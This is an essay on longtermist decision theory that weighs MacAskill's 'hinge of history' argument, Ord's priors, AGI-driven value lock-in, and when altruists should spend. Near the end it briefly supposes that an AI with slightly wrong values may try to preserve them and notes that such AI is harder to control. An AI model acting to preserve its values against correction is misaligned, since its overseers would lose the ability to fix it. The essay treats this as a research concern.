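Someone with access to the people who will decide the outcome could achieve much more with the same money than someone without it. Suppose the heads of AI projects, political leaders and their closest advisers number 1,000 and have half of the influence over a lock-in, while the other eight billion people share the rest equally. Each of the 1,000 then has eight million times as much influence as anyone else. If AGI lets a small group take power without needing soldiers, workers or voters, the gap would be even wider, and most people might have less influence over the future than their ancestors did.

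## Is the evidence for lock-in strong enough to overcome a very low starting probability?

Anyone who thinks a lock-in is coming soon and that people today can steer it is claiming to live at one of the most influential times there will ever be. MacAskill thinks this claim starts out with a tiny probability, because so few of the people who will ever live can be among the most influential. He also doubts the evidence is strong enough to make it likely.

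### A random person out of a trillion trillion

A prior is the probability someone assigns to a claim before considering the evidence specific to it. MacAskill sets his prior using Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. If n people ever live and m of them have some property, each person's prior for having it should be m/n. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing about her own sense of humour should give herself a 1 in 54,000 chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people.

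To apply this to influence, MacAskill estimates how many people will live. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people per century, that makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1% of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be a trillion trillion. The prior for being among the million most influential would then be

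10⁶/10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people ever live, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

He is testing the claim both that we are among the most influential people ever and that an enormous number of people will live after us. Someone who expects humanity to die out in 2100 would reject the second part, however important they think this century is.

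### How much evidence would it take?

A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence. It is the number of times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false:

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the new odds, but his calculations use the standard meaning. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million (odds of about 1 to 100 million) to 1 in 10 (odds of 1 to 9) takes a factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. Starting from one in a million trillion, it would take a factor of about 10¹⁷.

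By comparison, a randomised controlled trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for lock-in consists of informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics had examined closely when MacAskill was writing. He can't see why such arguments should count for three million times as much as a good trial.

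Evidence can overcome a very low prior, because Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of about 14 million. But the arguments for lock-in aren't independent, since most of them assume that people can align AGI and that somebody will gain enough power to use it.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimates the Bayes factor by comparing two probabilities. If we did live at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see signs of it, so the first probability is about 1. The second is the chance of seeing equally convincing signs in some other century. He suggests 1%, which would mean that people in one of the past hundred centuries had strong but misleading evidence that theirs was the most influential. He thinks this is conservative, because early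 Christianity, the life of Mohammed, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars might all have looked decisive at the time. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate is between 0.1% and 1%, though he says it feels "very made-up and very unstable".

The 1% figure treats all such signs as equally good. One could argue that the factor should be much higher because no earlier century had comparable evidence. Nobody during the Reformation, for example, could describe a machine that would keep values fixed for a million years. But people in any century could find something that set their evidence apart. A hundred centuries are also too few to establish a rate of false alarms far below 1%, even if none had produced one. Only the content of the arguments, not the historical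 record, could therefore justify a factor in the millions.

### Why the conclusion looks fishy

MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", which he distinguishes from merely unlikely. Every order of a shuffled pack of cards has the same probability, about 1 in 10⁶⁸. An order that looks random gives you no reason to doubt what you see, but if the cards come out in perfect order, from two to ace in every suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that is a plausible explanation that would make the perfect order quite likely.

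Suppose you deal a pack of cards and it comes out in perfect order. Before dealing, you were 99.9999% sure you had shuffled it, and an unshuffled pack is in perfect order half the time. The chance that you would forget to shuffle and then deal a perfect order was 1 in 2 million. The chance that you would shuffle and deal one anyway was about 1 in 10⁶⁸, so you almost certainly forgot to shuffle.

Faulty reasoning could also explain why someone concludes that we live at the most influential time. If faulty reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading someone to this conclusion, and the prior probability that the conclusion is true is 1 in 100 million, an error is 100,000 times as likely as the truth. MacAskill wouldn't suspect such an error if he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century, because no common mistake leads people to that result.

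He gives several reasons to expect mistakes. Events around us are easier to notice than those of the distant past or future. People who, like him, want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to overstate its likelihood. People have often misjudged how much events matter. For example, in the third century BCE, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

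People have also made the opposite mistake and failed to notice that they lived in an exceptional age. One commenter on the 2019 post points out that Lucretius and Newton both saw rapid progress around them but attributed it to humanity still being young. MacAskill answered that this gives him no reason to be more confident that this century is pivotal. If people sometimes overlook a real turning point, seeing signs of one is, if anything, slightly weaker evidence.

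How fishy the conclusion looks depends on the prior. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of error but a prior of 1 in 20, the conclusion would be 50 times as likely to be true as to result from an error. So its fishiness can't support the low prior, because the conclusion only looks fishy if we have already assumed one.

### Averaging over futures of different lengths

Mogensen points out that because we don't know N, the number of people who will ever live, the self-sampling assumption makes the prior the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N.

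William Kiely had already made this objection in the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. In one of his examples, humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The expected length of the future is about 900 centuries, and 1 divided by 900 is 0.11%. But the prior that this is the most influential century still to come is

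0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 10.09%

If this century is humanity's last, it is automatically the most influential of those remaining. The starting probability therefore can't be lower than the chance that humanity dies out this century.

Mogensen applies this to people. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last, each of us has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. In a comment on Mogensen's paper, Vasco Grilo made a similar calculation that included people in the past, and put the prior for this being the most important century at just under 1%.

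In the discussion of the 2019 post, MacAskill conceded that he had averaged incorrectly, and he later reworded the argument to say that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries. He considers only enormous values of n because he thinks those are the futures that matter to longtermists. The chapter includes this condition in the claim itself by requiring an astronomical number of future people. In Mogensen's example, the whole 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that we are the last generation. The chance that both humanity has an enormous future and we are among its million most influential people is still about one in a million trillion.

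Mogensen thinks MacAskill's wording changes the subject. Parfit called the present the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it. Under MacAskill's wording, if we knew we lived at the hinge, we would also know humanity was going to survive, so we wouldn't need to worry about extinction. Mogensen would require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. Kiely similarly objected that a generation that dies out may have had the power to create an enormous future, in which case its choices mattered a great deal.

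These replies help the Time of Perils view much more than the Value Lock-In view. Value lock-in requires a long future, so it can't happen in the short futures that raise Mogensen's average. People who believe in lock-in have to explain why the prior should be higher even if the future is long.

The prior is also not as low if we count only people who have lived so far. There have been at least 100 billion, so the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen adds that MacAskill can't rely much on this figure, because MacAskill's argument from rising influence assumes that people today are more influential than anyone before them.

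### Ord's prior

In the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior, but thought it was the wrong prior. MacAskill's prior is uniform, so it treats a century a billion years from now as being as likely as this one to be the most influential. Ord thought the probability should fall over time, especially because a lock-in or an extinction prevents any later one.

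His proposal starts from an event that has the same unknown chance of happening in every period. If every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, and n periods have passed without the event, the chance that it happens in the next period is

1/(n + 2)

Laplace's law of succession gives an event that hasn't happened in n centuries a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Ord prefers a variant, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1 and makes the result 1/(2n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the probability of a lock-in or similar event this century is 1 in 2,002 under Laplace's law or 1 in 4,002 under the Jeffreys prior.

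Ord thinks it makes more sense to measure time in human lives. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he counts the next century as a twentieth of human history, which raises the two figures to roughly 1 in 20 and 1 in 40.

This table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise each of these priors to 1 in 10, and what each would become with MacAskill's factor of 100.

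| Prior | Where it comes from | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 | Result of a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million trillion | MacAskill, a trillion trillion people | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10,000 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, a hundred trillion people | 11 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill's 2019 post | 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 4,002 | Ord, counting centuries (Jeffreys) | 445 | 2.4% |
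| 1 in 2,002 | Ord, counting centuries (Laplace) | 222 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 40 | Ord, counting lives (Jeffreys) | 4.3 | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting lives (Laplace) | 2.1 | 84% |

The choice of prior matters far more than any argument about AI, because the same evidence can leave the claim almost certainly false under one prior and make it probably true under another. But the rows don't all concern the same claim. Ord's figures are for a pivotal event this century, while MacAskill's are for being among the most influential people or living in the most influential century. Ord grants that a century with such an event would be the most influential only if people could affect the event's outcome.

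### MacAskill's rejoinder

MacAskill replied to Ord that setting priors so that such an extraordinary claim looks ordinary feels like pulling a rabbit out of a hat. He argued that the formula gives absurd answers for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to be 50% sure of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow her. The probabilities also don't add up. If exactly three people ever live, their chances of being the most influential come to

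1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4

although one of them has to be.

Ord answered that he would use the formula for events that rule out later ones, but not for superlatives when the total number of people is known. For lock-in, the probabilities don't have to sum to one, because the missing quarter is the chance that no lock-in happens in any of the three lifetimes.

Some of MacAskill's other objections are harder to answer. Starting the count with the first mammals gives a much lower probability than starting with the Industrial Revolution. Counting lives helps somewhat, because human populations were tiny for so long. The formula also gives the same probability to a lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values and of any other values, so adding enough of them together would make some lock-in almost certain. Ord suggested first estimating the wait for a 50% chance of each event,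 then adjusting the formula to fit. That removes the contradiction but makes the answer depend on a guess about how soon lock-in could happen, which is the point in dispute.

Ord also argued that someone unsure which prior is right should give some weight to each. If his prior of 1 in 20 gets 10% of the weight, the combined prior is at least 1 in 200. MacAskill objected that 2,000 centuries without a lock-in are evidence against Ord's prior. Ord accepted that his prior, counting in centuries, would have given humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a lock-in. He agreed that this might reduce or eliminate the effect of mixing.

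The size of the remaining effect again depends on how we count. If we count by lives lived, humanity has gone through about 20 periods without lock-in, and Ord's formula gave that a 1 in 21 chance. Suppose his prior had 10% of the weight at the start of human history, and the rest went to a prior on which lock-in before now was practically impossible. His prior would have about 0.5% of the weight today, and the mixture would give a probability of about 1 in 4,000. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of around 450, which is a lot for informal arguments to provide but far less than 11 million.

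In the chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He accepts that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but thinks the reasons for this should count as evidence rather than go into the prior. Both approaches give the same final probability as long as nobody counts the same reason twice. After counting these reasons, MacAskill thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, which would be very unlikely if they were picked at random from a trillion trillion people.

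### What a one-time lock-in changes

MacAskill's prior is so low because it gives everyone who ever lives an equal chance of being the most influential, and nearly all of those people live in the distant future. If values are completely locked in before they are born, the most influential people must live before or during the lock-in, so a uniform prior over everyone fits badly.

Suppose a trillion trillion people will live, but values lock in after the first 200 billion, and nobody born later can change anything important. The million most influential people must all be among the first 200 billion. Someone who knows that lock-in hasn't happened yet should therefore start with a 1 in 200,000 chance of being among the million most influential, not one in a million trillion. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 22,000, instead of about 10¹⁷. If the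 last generation before lock-in has most of the influence, the prior for its members is even higher.

One commenter objected that this kind of reasoning takes for granted that we live so early, which is very surprising. In the example, only one person in five trillion lives before the lock-in. But if the same number of people will live whether lock-in comes early, late or never, our being among the first 200 billion is equally surprising in each case, so it doesn't count against an early lock-in.

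Our early place in human history might be evidence against a long future. According to the doomsday argument, being this early would be less surprising if humanity died out soon, because we would then be a larger share of all the people who ever live. MacAskill thinks the self-indication assumption cancels out this argument. The assumption gives more prior weight to possible worlds with more people, since such worlds offer more chances to exist.

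None of this shows that lock-in is near. In the discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman argued that small populations and the chance that an earlier lock-in comes first both strongly favour earlier periods, but only once there is a real chance of lock-in and some people care about the long-run future. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each year from now on, lock-in would almost certainly happen within 10,000 years. But if it stayed impossible for the next million years, the fact that it happens only once would be no evidence about this century.

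MacAskill called Shulman's comment really important but described a world of this second kind, in which perhaps nobody can reliably influence the very long run until people have computers the size of solar systems. The most influential people would then live among an enormous population in the distant future. Another commenter noted that if the last generation before lock-in has the most influence, ours is very unlikely to be the most influential unless lock-in comes very soon.

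The prior for being highly influential therefore depends largely on the probability that values will lock in soon. Whether they will is a question about technology and politics, and we needn't reason about it as if we were randomly chosen people. Ord found it suspicious that a uniform prior would make lock-in or extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. He compared it to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists they needn't run an experiment because he already knows from the number of observers which theory is true.

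*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* lists several ways to resist MacAskill's argument. One is to reject the prior because it makes lock-in so improbable, rather than reject lock-in because the prior is so low. The post also suggests a weaker version of the Value Lock-In view, in which the lock-in eventually ends. This version is easier to believe, but it weakens the claim that this century is unique, because people who live after the lock-in ends might have as much influence as people today.

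Rejecting the uniform prior seems right for a lock-in that can happen only once, but that doesn't make Ord's figures correct. His formula assumes that the chance of lock-in has been constant throughout human history, whereas the argument from AGI implies that it was close to zero until recently. If so, 2,000 centuries without a lock-in are little evidence for either a high or a low chance in this one, and we have to estimate it from what we know about AGI.

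### Is AGI near, and would it permit lock-in?

The probability that AGI makes lock-in possible this century is the probability that AGI arrives this century multiplied by the probability that it would permit lock-in if it did. Evidence that raises one of these probabilities may not change the other.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 5% chance of permitting lock-in if it does, so that the probability of both is 1%. She then sees progress in AI that would be 36 times as likely if AGI were coming this century as if it weren't. Her probability for AGI rises to 90%, and her probability for both rises to 4.5%. Even certainty that AGI is coming would raise the probability of both only to 5%. To raise that 5% to 50%, she would need evidence about what AGI would make possible, with a Bayes factor of 19.

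Evidence that AGI is near can sometimes also be evidence for lock-in. If new evidence showed that one developer was about to pull far ahead of the others, it would suggest both that AGI was near and that somebody might gain enough power to impose a lock-in. But better scores on mathematics or programming tests don't show whether an institution could keep its goals unchanged for a million years.

MacAskill's objection to informal arguments is therefore stronger against lock-in than against the arrival of AGI. People can check forecasts of AGI against progress from year to year, but nobody has observed an institution run by AGI, and the evidence that lock-in is feasible consists mostly of reasoning about how such an institution might work. In experiments on today's models, the newer ones mostly keep to a goal during a short task, but a mind bound to drift within a thousand years could easily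 do the same, so the Bayes factor from these results is only slightly above 1.

An AI that did varied work for many years, learned from all of it and showed no measurable change in its goals would be much stronger evidence that lock-in is feasible, since people who doubt this would expect the goals to drift somewhat. A proof that the goals of any learning system must eventually change would be strong evidence against lock-in, even if AGI arrived soon.

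## Would this century be unique, and should altruists then act now?

Many forecasts put AGI within the next few decades, but they define it differently. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Wiblin reports that Ord's median date for transformative AI, which could, for example, take over the world, is 2038, with the caveat that "we don't know". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, but said that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, don't share many of his views. An AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs might still be unable to run a power station or an army, so the AGI that lock-in requires could come later than some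 of these dates.

Lock-in could also come long after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2040 and lock-in then has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the chance of lock-in by 2100 is about 26%, and the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until almost 2180. If the yearly chance is 2%, the chance by 2100 is about 70%. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction, but gives no figure.

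### Will later people have more influence?

Besides his argument from a low starting probability, MacAskill has a second, inductive argument against the hinge of history hypothesis. People's influence has grown over time, he says, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably have more influence than we do.

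MacAskill points out that a well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. That person didn't know about most of the natural risks to humanity and couldn't have reduced them anyway. MacAskill thinks a philanthropist in 1600 should have passed the money on to us. He thinks we are also better placed than people were in 1920 or 1970, though by a smaller margin. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. We still don't know how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse.

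He doesn't conclude that altruists should wait forever. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits leaves less of the future to improve.

Mogensen objects that MacAskill compares the good that direct spending could do at different dates, whereas a donor has to choose between spending and investing at the same date. The returns to investing may have risen too. In an invented example, a philanthropist in 1600 could do 1 unit of good by spending and 3 by investing, and one today could do 10 by spending and 8 by investing. Spending has become ten times as effective, which fits MacAskill's trend, but the better choice has changed from investing to spending.

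Mogensen also notes that MacAskill says little about whether people in, say, 1600 had more influence than people in 1200. Most of MacAskill's evidence is that we have more influence than everyone before us. His own method of setting priors would make that claim very improbable to begin with.

However much growing knowledge has helped altruists so far, it would no longer help them influence values after lock-in. Voters similarly know more about the candidates the day after an election, but can no longer use what they know. If lock-in comes in 2060, the growth of knowledge may be a reason to wait until 2050, but not until 2100. If lock-in is 500 years away, MacAskill's argument applies for most of that time. This reply to him therefore depends on evidence that lock-in is near.

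MacAskill's chapter accepts some reasons to think the present is special. Everyone lives on one planet, so one person can reach almost everybody else at once, and any sum of money is a larger share of the total than it would be in a civilisation spread across many stars. The economy is also growing unusually fast, and people are more likely to invent a decisive technology while progress is fast. This growth has to slow down eventually, because even at 2% a year, 10,000 years of growth would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But fast growth could continue for centuries, and people could remain on or near the Earth for thousands of years, so these facts make the next few thousand years look special, not this century in particular.

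### Why did MacAskill change his mind?

In the 2022 chapter, MacAskill thought it quite unlikely that we are among the most influential people ever. By 2025 he expected this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing predictions based on the "outside view", that we are unlikely to live at a crucial moment and long-run trends will continue, with predictions based on the "inside view" of what is driving events. He thinks people using the inside view did better at predicting the spread of coronavirus in early 2020, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

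He also thinks the evidence about AI has improved since 2017. AI models now do fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years.

These are good reasons to expect AGI sooner, but weaker reasons to expect lock-in. MacAskill says he wishes he had done the comparison more formally, and his list of remembered successes may leave out inside-view predictions that failed. His examples also all concern trends that people could check within a few years, so they don't show whether anyone can predict which institutions will last for a million years.

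The chapter is about how influential this century is, while the later estimate is about how pivotal it is. His two positions could both be true if this century settles a great deal but few people alive today can tell how to affect the outcome.

### What does it mean to settle a third of the variance?

Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread. It is the average squared distance from the expected value, so extreme outcomes count for much more than middling ones. If V is the value of the future and C is everything that happens this century, then

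Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

The first term is the variance we should expect to remain in 2100. The second is the variance that this century's events resolve by making the future look better or worse. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the second term is about a third of the total. He attributes most of that third to events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is 2,500. If this century moves the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, the remaining variance is about 1,667 in both cases, so the century resolves a third of the original variance. That is a very big change for a hundred years, but it still leaves a one in five chance that the future turns out the other way.

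If the other two thirds are spread evenly over the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries resolves about 0.07% of the total, and this century resolves 500 times as much as any of them. If a single later century instead resolves half of the total, this century comes second, but it still resolves about 2,000 times as much as the average of the other 999.

If MacAskill's estimate is right and this century resolves a third of what is still uncertain today, at most one later century could resolve more, because two would need more than the remaining two thirds. This century would therefore be the most or second most pivotal century from now on. The estimate doesn't cover past centuries, and the century of Confucius or of the American founders may have resolved a larger share of what was uncertain then.

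A later peak should matter to donors only if they can get resources to it. If we knew that one of the next 1,000 centuries would resolve half the variance but had no idea which, each would have an expected share of only about 0.07%, far below the one-third share for this century. Waiting for the peak would make sense only if people could recognise it in time and the money would probably last until then.

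Some of the variance also comes from luck. If an unpredictable accident decided which of two countries reached AGI first, it might resolve much of the variance without giving anyone an opportunity to do good.

### What if lock-in comes in stages?

Lock-in could be partial. Leaders on the way to lock-in escape velocity might at first secure only their own power. MacAskill also imagines a world that agrees on a few minimal moral norms, which gradually lead to a more complete lock-in. Rules about the rights of digital minds might become permanent decades before anyone divides up the stars.

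If each partial lock-in settles a third of whatever is still open, the first settles 33% of the total, the second 22% and the third 15%. The first then matters most, even though each settles the same share of what is open at the time. For the second to matter more than the first, it would have to settle over half of what remained. That is quite possible if the first covers only one country's constitution and the second covers the ownership of every star system in the galaxy.

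Early lock-ins can also affect later ones. If the first lock-in determines who gets to vote on dividing up space, it may settle much of the second. People living before the first would then have some influence over both, although they may find it hard to predict how the first will affect the second.

A stronger objection to the claim that this century is unique is that lock-ins may eventually end. If civilisation lasts 100 million years and each lock-in lasts about a million years, there could be around a hundred of them, and this century would be one of many pivotal periods. It could still be a far better time to act than an ordinary century.

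### Should altruists spend their money now?

MacAskill's case for waiting relies on compound growth. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the money's share of the world economy also grows about sevenfold. Harris's *Summary* explains that this is why it matters so much whether our opportunities are unusually good. They would have to be good enough to make up for this growth.

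A coming lock-in makes waiting to give riskier. Money invested at 5% a year grows 4.3-fold over 30 years. If there is a 50% chance that lock-in happens first and makes the money useless, the expected growth is still about 2.2-fold, so a donor would do better to wait. At that return, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the chance of lock-in during that year is below about 4.8%, and a 50% chance over 30 years is only about 2.3% a year.

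But a dollar may do less good later. Donors who compete with richer opponents for political influence may need a larger share of the world's money, not just more of it. Returns may also diminish, since funders usually pay for the best projects first. The next table compares the value of waiting 30 years with that of spending today, which is set to 1. Its last row assumes that four times as much money does only twice as much good.

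| What determines the good done | After 30 years, if there is no lock-in | Expected, with a 50% chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of money | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Share of the world economy | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| Square root of the amount | 2.1 | 1.04 |

With the same risk of lock-in, waiting can be clearly better than spending now, clearly worse or about as good. The risk is a reason to spend before lock-in happens, though not always today.

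Projects also take time to work, so the deadline for spending comes before lock-in itself. If lock-in is exactly 30 years away and a donor wants to fund a treaty that will take ten years to negotiate, the donor can wait at most 20 years, by which time the money will have grown 2.7-fold. A donor who waits 29 years will have four times the original sum but nothing useful to spend it on.

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending out. If the good done in a year is the square root of what a fund spends that year, spending 100 in one year does 10 units of good, while spending 25 in each of four years does 20. Uncertainty about when lock-in will happen is another reason. A fund that spends something every year will have achieved something if lock-in comes early and will have money left if it comes late.

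Donors may also learn by waiting. MacAskill gives an example in which someone's best option today is worth 1. A later person has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2, and otherwise has one worth only 0.5. The expected value of passing the resources on is 1.25, so waiting is better even without any financial return. But if the chance of lock-in in the meantime exceeds 20%, acting today is better, unless investment returns make up the difference.

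Some resources can't be saved for later. Machine-learning researchers currently influence AI companies by choosing where to work, but according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. A large donor may have a reason to save some money, because shortly before AGI it could pay for huge amounts of research by AI into how to handle the transition. So researchers may need to act now even if donors should hold back part of their money.

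### What could people do before a lock-in?

In the same essay, MacAskill suggests ways to delay lock-in or improve its outcome. He warns that nobody has examined them thoroughly and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

To prevent autocracy, governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers. Companies could limit what even their senior executives can access. MacAskill also wants to stop any single country from becoming dominant, since even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needed its citizens' labour. Some of the equipment and factories needed for advanced chips are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Democracies outside the United States could build more of these, which would give them bargaining power while chips are scarce.

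Another proposal is to make major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could instead be a fixed amount of computation, which would matter if digital minds could live through centuries of their own history in 20 calendar years. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

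Intelsat's members still had their own governments and armies when they renegotiated, whereas a temporary world government might no longer need anyone's consent to continue. Temporary commitments therefore work best alongside measures that keep power divided.

Rules for space could block another route to dominance. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that claimed much of this energy first could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. MacAskill suggests banning large claims until countries agree on how to divide space, perhaps with a rule that takes effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except for science. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now because hardly anyone expects it to matter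 soon. But a country about to gain a billion times more energy would have a strong incentive to break the treaty.

MacAskill would also like to slow the whole transition, which would give people more time to notice a bad lock-in coming. He asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine the technological progress of the last century happening in ten years, with people thinking and deciding no faster than before. Three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day.

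Countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, which rivals could check fairly easily. Limits on software progress would be much harder to enforce. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would probably prefer a slower transition, because very rapid change threatens whoever is in power. Each could start with a small limit and continue only if the other did the same. A leading country could also offer to share the benefits of superintelligence, since 80% of a very large gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. But such an offer has the same commitment problem as any other promise between rivals.

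MacAskill also suggests training AI to revise its moral views well, instead of giving it a fixed set. An AI with slightly wrong values may try to preserve them, while one with a slightly flawed way of reasoning about ethics might correct itself. He expects companies to resist this approach because they want predictable products. An AI that can revise its moral views is also harder to control.

### Is reducing existential risk enough?

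Many longtermists work mainly on existential risk. Bostrom's Maxipok principle is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue against making this the only priority, because a lock-in could make the future considerably better or worse without being an existential catastrophe.

In their main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% worse at every later date. Under maxipok, governments should form one.

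They calculate the change in expected value from an action x, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing useful, as

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

where P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the government therefore makes the future worse by 4. If the extinction risk had been 10%, the first term would have been 10 and the government would have been worth having. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but how often it does so depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

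Maxipok would be a better guide if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi think this is unlikely, partly because groups with different values may divide up space. If one group uses its share extremely well and the others waste theirs, the value of the future depends on the size of the first group's share and could fall anywhere between the extremes. Increasing that share from 20% to 25% could be very valuable even if it prevented no catastrophe.

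They recommend working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Rival countries can also agree more easily that humanity should survive than on which values should shape the future. Someone trying to prevent extinction usually knows which outcome to avoid, while someone trying to improve a lock-in may be wrong about what would count as an improvement.

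### Could acting on the argument bring lock-in closer?

People who believe that the next few decades will decide the future have a strong reason to make sure their own side wins. MacAskill's proposals include speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't become dominant. That could intensify an international arms race and leave everyone less time to make AI safe. His proposal to slow the transition might work better if one country had a large lead, but a country would also need such a lead to impose its values on the rest.

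A single international project to build AGI would reduce racing but put enormous power in one place. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (February 2026), MacAskill favoured a coalition of democracies over any single actor. A coalition is safer only if its members can still restrain one another after they build AGI. If one member controls the computers or the training of the AI, the others may have little power in practice.

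There is even an argument for concentrating power in good hands. MacAskill's essay considers a model in which a very good future requires getting several decisions right. If two groups each make one decision and each has a 50% chance of getting it right, the chance that both do is 25%. A single wise ruler who has a 40% chance of getting both right, and otherwise gets both wrong, would be more likely to bring about a very good future, despite being less reliable on each decision.

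The model is dangerous because almost any faction could use it to justify taking power. The 40% is the faction's own estimate of its wisdom, and MacAskill warns that people who gain power may not act as nobly as they expected to. If the true figure is below 25%, concentrating power makes things worse, and nobody may be able to reverse the change. MacAskill generally prefers strategies that distribute power or succeed by persuading others. For the same reason, altruists should be especially suspicious of plans that only work if their own group is in charge.

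Delay is usually the safer choice, because losing a few years matters little compared with a bad lock-in that lasts millions. But if careful developers stop and reckless ones continue, delay may change who reaches AGI first, and if the yearly risk of extinction is high, every extra year before the world becomes safer adds to the danger. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay that did nothing to lower that risk would reduce the expected value of the future by about 1%. To make up for that loss, the delay would have to improve the expected value of the eventual outcome by slightly more than 1%.
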